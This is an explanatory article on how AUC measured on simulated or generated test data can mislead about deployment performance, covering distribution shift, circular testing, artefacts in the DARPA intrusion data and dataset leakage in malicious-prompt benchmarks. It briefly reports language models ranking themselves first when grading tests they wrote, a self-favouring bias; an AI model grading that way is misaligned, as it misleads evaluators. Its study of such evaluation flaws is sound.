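# Classifier performance measured on simulated data, and how far it holds in deployment

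## Classifier scores, ROC curves and simulated test data

A binary classifier sorts inputs into positives, which it should flag, and negatives, which it should leave alone. Banks use classifiers to find fraud in account applications, hospitals to find disease in scans, security teams to find intruders in system logs, and AI companies to find conversations in which people seek harmful help. Real positives in these settings are often rare, private or dangerous to collect, so evaluators often test on simulated data, which are examples made for the test. They usually report the result as one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers).

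### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers give each input a score, which should be higher the more the input looks like a positive. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every input that scores at or above it. At that threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags. Medical papers call the TPR "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for one minus the FPR.

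Suppose a test set holds three positives, scoring 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negatives, scoring 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Moving the threshold down through the scores gives these rates:

| Threshold | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
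| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. A classifier that scores at random traces the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, and a perfect one goes up the left side and then along the top.

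The area under the curve is the sum of four strips, one for each negative. Each strip is a quarter of the plot wide, and its height is the share of positives that outscore that negative. One of the three positives outscores the negative that scored 0.8, and all three outscore each of the other negatives, so the area is ¼ × (⅓ + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.83.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs. The positive at 0.9 beats all four negatives, and the positives at 0.7 and 0.4 beat three each, so ten pairs of twelve are in the right order. AUC is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting as half:

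AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive and S⁻ that of a random negative. Statisticians know the count of correctly ordered pairs as the Mann–Whitney U statistic.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all seven scores would change their values but not their order, so the AUC would stay at 0.83. The AUC also does not depend on any particular threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers before anyone has decided how many false alarms are tolerable.

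### Four populations

An AUC measures how well a classifier performs on a particular population of inputs. The training data are the examples the classifier learned from. Simulated test data are manufactured examples the evaluator scores it on. Held-out real data are real cases the developer kept out of training. The deployment distribution is the population of inputs the classifier receives in use, with its own mix of cases. An evaluator wants the AUC on the deployment distribution but usually has to use the AUC on one of the others.

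In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations, to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They generated the training examples with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and evaluated the probes on six outside datasets. Five were natural text, such as medical dialogues, and one was synthetic, so most of the final score reflects performance on real data.

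The outside datasets also differed from the deployment distribution. GPT-4o labelled them, and the researchers removed cases with ambiguous or low-confidence labels, then balanced each set so that half its samples were high-stakes. A live chatbot would have many ambiguous conversations and probably a far smaller share of high-stakes ones.

Real records can also be unrepresentative because a label may exist only for the cases that an earlier filter let through. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, describe this problem for banks, which never learn whether a rejected applicant was a fraudster. The filter in their data was light, mostly regulatory and eligibility checks. Elsewhere it may be an older fraud model, in which case the test set lacks the cases that looked most suspicious.

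### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution used for testing and the distribution in deployment. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) aimed to standardize the terminology, because different authors used different names for the same thing. Its definitions compare training data with deployment data (called "test" data in the paper), but they also apply to comparing a simulated test set with deployment. If x is an input's features and y is its label, the AUC of a fixed classifier depends only on P(x | y), the distributions of features among positives and among negatives.

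In a prevalence shift, also called prior probability shift, the share of positives P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example in which positives make up half the training data and 70 per cent of the cases in use, while the normal distribution of x within each class is unchanged. The AUC stays the same. If each negative in the small test set above were replaced by 100 copies, 1,000 of the 1,200 positive-negative pairs would be in the right order, so the AUC would still be 0.83. However, a threshold of 0.4 would now produce 100 false positives and three true positives.

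In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y | x), the chance that a given input is positive, stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate it with a single feature whose values cluster around −2 and 2 in training and around −1 and 1 in use. An input at zero is as likely to be positive as negative, and with their numbers the density of inputs at zero is about twenty times as high in use as in training, so even the best possible ranking gets more pairs wrong. The same thing happens in the toy test set if we replace the negative scoring 0.1 with one scoring 0.6, perhaps an honest customer spending heavily on a trip abroad. Nine of the twelve pairs are then in order, for an AUC of 0.75.

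Concept shift is a change in what the label means, so P(y | x) differs even though the inputs look the same. Suppose an AI company rewrites its usage policy and the request scoring 0.2, formerly harmless, becomes a violation. The scores are unchanged, but there are now four positives and three negatives, and eight of the twelve positive-negative pairs are in order, giving an AUC of 0.67. If the new policy had instead made the request scoring 0.8 a violation, the AUC would have risen to 1. A simulation can introduce concept shift without anyone noticing if the rule that labels the simulated examples differs from the judgement of the people who label real ones. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating the share of positives in unlabelled data, calls concept shift the hardest type of shift because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation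 between inputs and labels.

The first two kinds can be hard to tell apart. A hospital's new scans may differ from its old ones because more of the patients are ill, because the images themselves have changed, or for both reasons. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes estimating the new share of positives, adjusting for it, and comparing the old and new scans again. If the difference disappears, prevalence explains it; otherwise, the images have changed too.

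Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance Under Varying Class Distributions*, warned against assuming that prevalence changes on its own, because a class may contain subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates. If the positive scoring 0.9 represents a type of fraud that disappears, prevalence falls, but the AUC also falls, to six of eight pairs, or 0.75. Webb and Ting raised the same objection for problems in which the features cause the class.

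*A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) argues that the objection applies mainly to one of two types of domain, a division that Moreno-Torres and colleagues later built on. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so the number of patients can rise without the symptoms of the disease changing. In credit card fraud, on their account, the user's behaviour determines the class, so when behaviour changes, the features of each class are likely to change too. The textbook invariance of AUC is mathematically sound, but it is a safer guide for a stable disease than for fraud, where the mix of schemes changes.

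### How evaluators make simulated data

The oldest kind of generator is a statistical formula, and this method is called parametric simulation. Stolte, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation*, used it to study comparisons between five classification methods. They specified the distributions of up to 150 features and the correlations among them. Some features were normally distributed, while others were skewed, two-peaked or prone to outliers. The computer drew 100 rows at a time. A logistic model turned each row x into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀβ)), where β is a list of weights, and a random draw with that probability determined the row's label. Because the researchers specified both the feature distributions and the logistic model, they knew exactly how features and labels were related.

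Plasmode simulation keeps the real features and simulates only the outcome. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers resample rows of features from a real dataset, then generate new outcomes for those rows with a model whose effects they have either chosen or estimated from the original data. In one study it describes, Franklin and colleagues resampled patients' characteristics and treatments without modification, which preserved the associations among them, and then simulated the outcomes with a known treatment effect. A plasmode dataset cannot go beyond the original sample, whereas a formula can generate extreme cases. Stolte and colleagues note that little empirical evidence supports the common belief that plasmode data are more realistic.

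In a staged testbed, people or scripts act out the positives. To test detectors of insider threats, meaning employees who abuse their access, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues wrote fictional narratives of wrongdoing and injected the matching activity into recordings of real users at work, so only the positives were invented (*Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*).

A generative model learns the patterns of a real dataset and then produces new records. Jesus and colleagues built their Bank Account Fraud datasets this way, from applications to a large consumer bank. They reduced the data to thirty features, added random noise to protect the applicants, and trained 70 versions of CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables. In such a network, one model generates records while a second learns to distinguish them from the training records, and each improves in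 response to the other. They sampled 2.5 million rows from the trained generator and kept a million per dataset, selected so that the monthly volume of applications and the monthly fraud rate, between 0.85 and 1.5 per cent, roughly matched the original.

The newest method is to ask a language model to write the examples. The 2025 paper *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write system log messages, 1 per cent of which showed signs of an insider threat. Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o were then both used to detect the threats, and Sonnet did better on nearly every measure. Sonnet had also written the messages, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with its own style. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the first results relied too heavily on particular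 words. They then had the model invent varied situations before writing the messages, and filtered out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

### Why evaluators simulate, and what they want to know

The most common reason for using simulated data is that nobody will release real data. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer say that the difficulty of obtaining suitable data is a significant obstacle to research on insider threats. Companies' activity logs contain a lot of material they cannot release. Publishers of real data sometimes disguise it so thoroughly that it loses much of its usefulness. Jesus and colleagues point to a public set of about 300,000 card transactions whose features are mathematical mixtures of the originals, with names like V1 and V2.

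On its security blog, Microsoft compares synthetic attack logs with the traditional practice of running real attacks in a controlled laboratory, which it calls accurate but slow and hard to scale. Synthetic logs also let a team test a detector on rare or new attacks, and repeat the same test whenever the detector changes. Statisticians also use simulations because they know the true answer and can check results against it, whereas in a bank's records, frauds that went unnoticed aren't marked as fraud.

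Despite these advantages, simulated cases may differ from real ones in the features a classifier uses. According to Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat defenses* (2025), detectors trained on synthetic sets such as CERT, a standard collection of simulated insider activity, often fail on live networks. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) reports that generated data loses patterns in the timing and speed of transactions and in the links between accounts, all of which fraud teams rely on. However, McKenzie and colleagues found that probes trained on examples generated by GPT-4o generalised robustly to their outside datasets.

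An AUC of 0.95 on simulated data means that a random simulated positive scores higher than a random simulated negative 95% of the time. How well does that predict the classifier's ranking of real cases?

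## How assumptions built into a simulation determine the AUC

An evaluator who writes a simulation decides how far apart the positives and negatives lie, how much each class varies, and how the features correlate. Those decisions can determine the AUC before anyone trains a classifier. This is clearest when the simulation draws the scores in each class from a normal distribution, because a short formula then gives the AUC exactly.

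### The two-normal formula

The binormal model assumes that the positives' scores are normally distributed with mean μ1 and standard deviation σ1, and the negatives' scores with mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes it as by far the most frequently used parametric model of the ROC curve. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) applies it to the credit scores of borrowers who default and borrowers who don't.

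The proof is short, and *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) sets it out. Subtract a random negative's score from a random positive's score. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean μ1 − μ0 and variance σ1² + σ0². The positive outscores the negative whenever this difference is above zero, so

AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ0)/√(σ1² + σ0²))

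where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

If a simulation sets the means of the positives and negatives 2 apart and both standard deviations at 1, the simulated AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. If the real standard deviations are both 2, the real AUC is Φ(2/√8), or 0.76. The simulation overestimates the AUC by 0.16, even though its means are correct, because real cases vary more than simulated ones. If only the positives vary that much, the real AUC is 0.81.

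Solving the formula for the gap gives √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) when both standard deviations are 1. An evaluator can therefore obtain an AUC of 0.95 by setting the gap to 2.33, or 0.99 by setting it to 3.29, without using any information about fraud or disease.

Other generators have similar settings, although they are harder to see. Asking a language model to write clearly dangerous requests widens the gap between positives and negatives, and asking actors to repeat one script reduces the variation among the positives.

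### Signals that occur together

Most classifiers combine several signals. A fraud model might use an unfamiliar device, an unusual hour, a foreign address and a large payment. A simple generator first labels a record as fraudulent or honest, then draws each signal independently given that label. In real records, an honest customer on a trip abroad may show all four signals at once, so each additional signal adds less evidence of fraud than it does in the simulation.

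Suppose there are k signals. Within each class, every signal has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has correlation ρ. Each signal's mean is higher by d among positives. The classifier adds the signals up, which is the best weighting here because they are interchangeable. The total is then higher by kd among positives. Its variance within each class is k + k(k − 1)ρ: there are k variances of 1, and k(k − 1) covariances of ρ. This is a special case of the rule in *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024), which gives the variance of any weighted sum as βᵀΣβ, where β is the list of weights and Σ the table of variances and covariances. Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives

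separation² = k·d²/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and the AUC is Φ(separation/√2).

If ten signals each separate the classes by 0.5 standard deviations and are independent, the squared separation is 2.5 and the AUC is 0.87. If each pair is correlated at 0.5, the squared separation falls to 0.45 and the AUC to 0.68. One signal alone would give 0.64, so the other nine correlated signals add only 0.04.

| Correlation within each class | AUC with 10 signals | AUC with 100 signals |
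|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of signals. With 100 signals, a simulation that omits a correlation of only 0.1 gives a near-perfect AUC when the real AUC is 0.86. At a correlation of 0.5, the real AUC cannot exceed 0.69, however many signals the classifier uses. Slightly negative correlations would have the opposite effect. With ten signals and a correlation of −0.05, the real AUC is 0.93, and a simulation that assumed independence would underestimate it.

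### Deliberately wrong simulations

Stolte and colleagues tested how much it matters when a simulation's settings are wrong. They defined a true data-generating process, measured the performance of five classification methods on it, and then ran simulations with one setting wrong at a time. They shifted or rescaled the features, gave every pair of features the same correlation, replaced all the distributions with standard normal ones, or changed how strongly the features affected the label.

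As expected, with two or ten features, halving the strength of that last relation made the estimated AUC too low, and doubling it generally made the estimate slightly too high. With two features, the true AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99, which left little room for overestimation. Other mistakes had less predictable effects. With 50 features, the estimated AUC was too low whether the researchers stretched or squeezed the features, while the estimated accuracy, the share of correct classifications, was too high.

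Wrong correlations had little effect on the results in this study, which seems to contradict the ten-signal example. But the true correlations were mostly near zero, and Stolte and colleagues could only test wrong values between −0.2 and 0.2 because larger ones caused numerical problems. With 50 features, setting every correlation to 0.2 raised the estimates, probably because the features determined the label in their model, so features that moved together could push more cases towards a clear yes or no. In the ten-signal example, the class determines the signals instead.

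Plasmode simulation avoided errors in the feature distributions because it uses real features. But errors in the outcome model, which sets how strongly those features predict fraud, distorted its results as much as those of parametric simulation.

### Circular testing

A generative model learns its parameters from real data, so nobody chooses the gap between classes or the correlations between features by hand. The model still makes mistakes, and an evaluator can hide them by circular testing, which means using the same generator for the training data and the test data.

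Researchers on inverse problems, who infer from measurements what produced them, call a closely related issue the "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) defines this as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to make synthetic data and to invert it. The textbook it cites advises making the data with a solver unconnected to the one being tested. *AdjointFlow* (2026) includes a milder check, with training data from one numerical approximation to the physics of scattered waves and test data from coarser approximations, which changed the measurements by up to 10 per cent.

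*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) acknowledges that its training and test images came from the same process, but argues that this circularity should not invalidate its comparison between methods. A different process might make all the results worse without changing which method is best. The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers varied the amount of blur in the test images.

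van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, examined the problem for classifiers and found that neither the score nor the order was safe. Their explanation is that a classifier can learn its generator's mistakes. Suppose that a bank's 5,000 training records happen to contain almost no fraud on Tuesdays. A generator that overfits may turn this accident into a firm rule. A classifier trained on the generated records learns the rule, and a test on more records from the same generator rewards it. Real fraudsters also work on Tuesdays, so in use the rule is worthless.

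In the main experiment, the researchers trained 20 copies of the table generator CTGAN on the same real records, each from a different random start. For each copy, they trained a small neural network on part of its output and tested it on the rest, on output from the other copies, and on real records that no generator had seen. The paper labels the results only as "performance", though the tables before and after them report AUC.

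| Dataset | Real records | Same generator | Other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons (toy shapes) | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Circles (toy shapes) | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SEER (prostate cancer) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Covid-19 (patient records) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

On Circles, the network performed close to chance on real data but scored 0.82 on data from its own generator. On SEER, a generator large enough to overfit led to a large overestimate of performance, while one too small to fit the data well led to a slight underestimate.

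The researchers then compared seven classification methods on SEER. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, had the highest AUC on real data (0.869), and a deep neural network had the lowest (0.767). The same-generator test ranked XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, first and logistic regression fourth. It overstated the deep network's AUC by 0.08 but got logistic regression's almost exactly right. Flexible methods can copy more of a generator's mistakes, and CTGAN's are probably especially easy for a neural network to copy because CTGAN is one too. The claim that circular testing preserves the ranking is therefore weak when a comparison includes both simple and flexible methods.

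### Testing across several generators

Testing on data from the other generators removed most of the upward bias and recovered the true ranking of all seven methods. This works because generators that start from different random settings tend to overfit in different ways. For example, if a classifier has learned a rule about Tuesdays from one generator's data, that rule won't raise its score on data from a generator without it.

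On SEER, the estimate was still 0.06 too high, although the results varied a lot between runs. All 20 generators were trained on the same real records, so several could have reproduced the same chance pattern. Van Breugel and colleagues saw no overall sign of upward bias from this. They suggest that training each generator on a separate portion of the records would reduce the risk, but each would then have less data to learn from. The generators also shared a design, so if CTGAN cannot represent some pattern in the real data, none of the 20 will reproduce it.

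Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, worked out which errors extra datasets can remove. They considered averaging the predictions of models trained on m synthetic datasets, and showed that the expected squared error is

(MV + SDV)/m + RDV + (SDB + MB)² + noise

MV is the variance from training each model on a random synthetic sample, SDV is the variance between generators, and RDV is the variance from having one particular real dataset. SDB is the bias of the generators and MB is the bias of the models. Only the first term shrinks as m grows. Two datasets give half of the possible benefit and ten give 90 per cent, but no number of datasets reduces the bias. The result concerns squared error in training, not AUC in testing, but the same reasoning applies because averaging cancels the errors that generators make independently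 and leaves the ones they share.

Evaluators who generate tests with language models have fewer independent generators to choose from, and there is another source of circularity because the model that writes a test often grades it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write translation tests in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts, the model that had written each test graded the translations, and on average each model ranked itself first.

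In a ranking of three models, each model placed between 0.26 and 0.55 places higher on the test it had written and graded itself than on the other models' tests. When an independent metric was used for grading, the advantage fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 places. Writing the test therefore accounts for only part of the bias, and grading for much of the rest. The study is about translation, but an evaluator who asks one language model to write misuse requests, label them and detect them is also using a model to test itself. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, 2025) also found bias in tests of search engines when language models had written the queries, the relevance labels or both.

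### Lost tails and missing kinds of case

Different generators may all leave out the same kinds of case. An AUC is an average over the kinds of positive, so the effect of leaving some out is easy to calculate. Suppose a generator covers 80 per cent of real positives, and a classifier has an AUC of 0.95 on those. If it ranks the missing 20 per cent no better than chance, its real AUC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.86. If it scores most of them below ordinary negatives and has an AUC of 0.2 on that group, its real AUC is 0.80. Leaving out kinds of negative that the classifier tends to mistake for positives also makes the simulated AUC too high.

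A generator is most likely to miss rare cases, the tails of a distribution, because it has few examples of them to learn from. Van Breugel and colleagues give the example of a generative adversarial network that produces many old patients and hardly any young ones. On their Covid-19 data, classifiers trained on a single synthetic dataset did worse on most minority groups than classifiers trained on real data. More rare cases can be lost when developers train new generators on the output of old ones, which earlier research found erases the tails of the original distribution.

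Language models also tend to write less varied text than people do. Xu and colleagues asked for a range of topics, lengths and styles, but all three models used a narrower vocabulary than human writers. Selecting the more varied texts reduced the models' bias towards themselves but did not remove it. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) found that classifiers learned faster from generated text than from real text and overfitted more. The paper interprets this as a sign that the generated text was less diverse.

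A simulation that leaves out the tails of the real data is one way to get the standard deviation wrong in the two-normal formula. If a generator reproduces the mean of each class but only half the standard deviation, a real AUC of 0.76 becomes 0.92 in simulation.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) proves that, without limits on how abruptly a classifier's answers can change, synthetic data cannot rule out the worst possible failure on cases the generator never produces. Two classifiers can agree on everything the generator produces and give opposite answers everywhere else, and no amount of synthetic test data will distinguish them. The researchers built such a classifier for pictures of big cats and bears by training it on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error rate was up to 0.5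 per cent on synthetic images and 99.25 per cent on real ones.

Odunlami and colleagues point out that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce that classifier. They also trained 90 neural networks of different designs on synthetic images alone. The networks that made more errors on synthetic images generally made more on real ones, and for one image generator the synthetic error accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the real error. This is good evidence that a synthetic test can sort a wide range of networks roughly by quality. It is weaker evidence about the level of the real error, since two error rates can rise together while one stays far above the other. It also doesn't show whether a synthetic test can rank methods that perform similarly, such as the seven tested on SEER, whose real AUCs lay within about 0.10 of each other.

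### Simulations that are harder than reality

Simulated data can also make a classifier look worse than it is. One cause is the noise that some publishers add to protect the people in their records. If the two classes' real mean scores are 2 apart and both real standard deviations are 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84. A generator that only loosely reproduces the relation between features and label will have a similar effect.

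A mismatch between training and test data can also lower the score. In a small experiment on breast cancer images, *Generation of synthetic data using breast cancer dataset and classification with resnet18* (2024) reports nearly 100 per cent accuracy for a network trained and tested on synthetic images. A network trained on real images scored 81 per cent on synthetic images, lower than on real ones. *Silencer* (2025) likewise found that some language models scored lower than they should on tests written by models.

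In the CTGAN experiment, the Covid-19 records are the clearest example of simulated data being harder to classify than real data. The network scored 0.91 on real patients, 0.83 on data from its own generator and 0.82 on data from the other generators. A poor fit between the generators and the records could explain why both synthetic estimates were too low, but van Breugel and colleagues don't give a cause for this dataset. An evaluator who corrected the 0.83 by subtracting 0.10, the average inflation from circular testing, would have reported 0.73.

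## Artefacts that reveal how an example was made

When positive and negative examples come from different sources, a classifier may be able to tell them apart by traces of the source, even if the generator imitates fraud fairly well. Suppose a bank tests a fraud classifier on honest applications from its own records and fraudulent ones from a language model. The bank's software stores an income as 42000, and the language model usually writes 42,000. The classifier can then find most of the fraud by checking for a comma. In deployment, all applications pass through the same software, so the comma no longer helps.

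The comma is an artefact, or shortcut. If an artefact appears in a share a₁ of positives and a share a₀ of negatives, a classifier that looks at nothing else has

AUC = ½ + (a₁ − a₀)/2

A comma in 60 per cent of the simulated frauds and none of the honest applications therefore gives an AUC of 0.80.

Most classifiers combine artefacts with real evidence. Suppose that 60 per cent of the frauds in the test data contain a comma, and none of the honest applications do. Suppose also that the real evidence alone gives an AUC of 0.76, and that the classifier ranks every application with a comma above every application without one. The test AUC is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.76, or 0.90. If no application in deployment contains a comma, the AUC returns to 0.76. If a software update puts commas into 60 per cent of all applications, the AUC falls to 0.64, because honest applications with a comma now outrank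 frauds without one.

### Attacks on a simulated air force base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Real network traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base and launched attacks on the simulated network. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the background traffic resembled that of a government site with hundreds of users, and that the 1999 data included more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann describe both the traffic and the attacks as realistic in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*.

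In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that its simulated background traffic, which should be the only source of false alarms, would trigger them as often as real traffic does. Real networks carry a lot of harmless garbage, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and as far as McHugh could tell, the designers had not considered it. The simulated network also carried very little traffic. On the four days McHugh checked, it carried between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500.

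McHugh found the attacks unrealistic too. The 1998 data contained 64 probes (scans for weaknesses) and 99 denial-of-service attacks, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity in practice. Nearly all the attacks targeted a handful of machines, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest of the network. McHugh worked mainly from published descriptions and left open whether these flaws had affected the results, but argued that the evaluators had to show they hadn't.

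Every network packet has a time-to-live value (TTL), a counter that each router reduces by one so that lost packets eventually expire. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, report that one of their earlier detectors caught many attacks because the hostile packets' TTL was one lower than that of the background traffic. They believe this difference, which a real attacker's packets would not have, arose because the laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different physical machines, even when both used the same network address.

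To find out how much artefacts like this could help a detector, they built one that "could not possibly work". It checks one byte of each packet that opens a connection, such as the TTL or a quarter of the sender's address, and raises an alarm if that byte has a value that did not occur in training. They trained it on a week without attacks and tested it on the two weeks of the official evaluation. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45 per cent) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had detected between 40 and 55 per cent with up to 100 false alarms.

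The detector worked because the simulated background was so uniform. Mahoney and Chan compared it with traffic to a university department's main server:

| Feature of incoming traffic | Different values in simulation | Different values on real server |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live | 9 | 177 |
| TCP window size | 7 | 523 |
| Web browser or other client | 5 | 807 |

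The real sample was several times larger and a few years newer, and it came from only one server, so some of the difference has nothing to do with simulation. But half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1 per cent of the traffic, and new ones were rare after that, while new addresses kept appearing at a steady rate on the real server. An unfamiliar address was therefore a good sign of an attack in the simulation, although on a public web server it usually belongs to a new visitor.

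Some artefacts came from the attacks instead. Simulated mail connections always opened with a greeting command, except in two attacks. About 3 per cent of real mail connections also skip the greeting, and an attacker could easily add it. The laboratory's imitation of another attack, a flood called smurf, produced packets with checksum errors, which the real attack would not produce.

### Mixing in real traffic

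Because the simulated data had been expensive to make, Mahoney and Chan proposed keeping its attacks and adding real traffic to the background, one hour for every hour of simulation, with the timestamps shifted to match. A feature that takes 29 values in the simulation and 24,924 on the real server takes at least 24,924 in the mixture, so the simulation's uniformity disappears.

Most of the one-byte detector's success disappeared with it:

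| Byte examined | Attacks detected / false alarms, simulation | Attacks detected / false alarms, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

All four detections by the first byte were of the neptune attack. This attack forges its address from an unassigned part of the internet, so a strange address is a reasonable clue.

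They then tested five more serious detectors. One of these, SPADE, flags improbable combinations of addresses and ports, and its results offer a nearly controlled comparison. Using the sender's address, it detected six attacks in the simulation but only one or two in mixed traffic. When it used only the destination, it detected eight in the simulation and between seven and nine in mixed traffic. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the added traffic removed the artefact without making detection harder in general.

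After the mixing, LERAD, a detector that learns its own rules, went from 87 detections to 30. It discarded about half its rules because they raised false alarms on attack-free traffic. Mahoney and Chan also judged whether each detection made sense given how the attack worked. Sensible detections fell from 49 to 25 and the others from 38 to 5. They call their criteria somewhat subjective, and LERAD was their own system, but the loss of about half the sensible detections still shows that even a reasonable clue can be too common in real traffic to use.

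Mixing in real traffic only works where real traffic of the same kind exists. The university server had no telnet traffic, for example, so mixing could not remove any artefacts in simulated telnet sessions. Mixing could also create a new artefact for a classifier trained on labelled attacks, since all the real traffic would be negative and all the attacks simulated. None of the detectors in this study learned from labelled attacks, and Mahoney and Chan adjusted several so that their rules would not depend on telling real from simulated traffic.

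Six years later, the original data was still in wide use. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, showed that a general tool for studying networks could easily extract many of the data's known artefacts.

### Prompts from eighteen datasets

Researchers who test classifiers for malicious prompts often combine several datasets, which can introduce similar artefacts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, Fomin (2026) studied 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47 per cent of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. Some datasets consist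 of collected text, such as emails from the energy company Enron, while others are constructed, such as BIPIA, which inserts malicious instructions into emails, code and tables.

Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier that can recognise these 11 datasets can label their prompts correctly. With the sizes and shares Fomin lists, a classifier that identified every prompt's dataset and scored the prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset would have an AUC of 0.97.

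The main classifier was a probe, a logistic regression on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. Fomin first tested it with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts into five parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The AUC was 0.996, and it was 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. In both tests, the classifier had been trained on other prompts from the same datasets.

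Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) prevents this by training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out, for each in turn. The AUC fell to 0.912. The share of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent, about a twentyfold increase. The same thing happened with three other language models:

| Model | Cross-validated AUC | LODO AUC |
|---|---|---|
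| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

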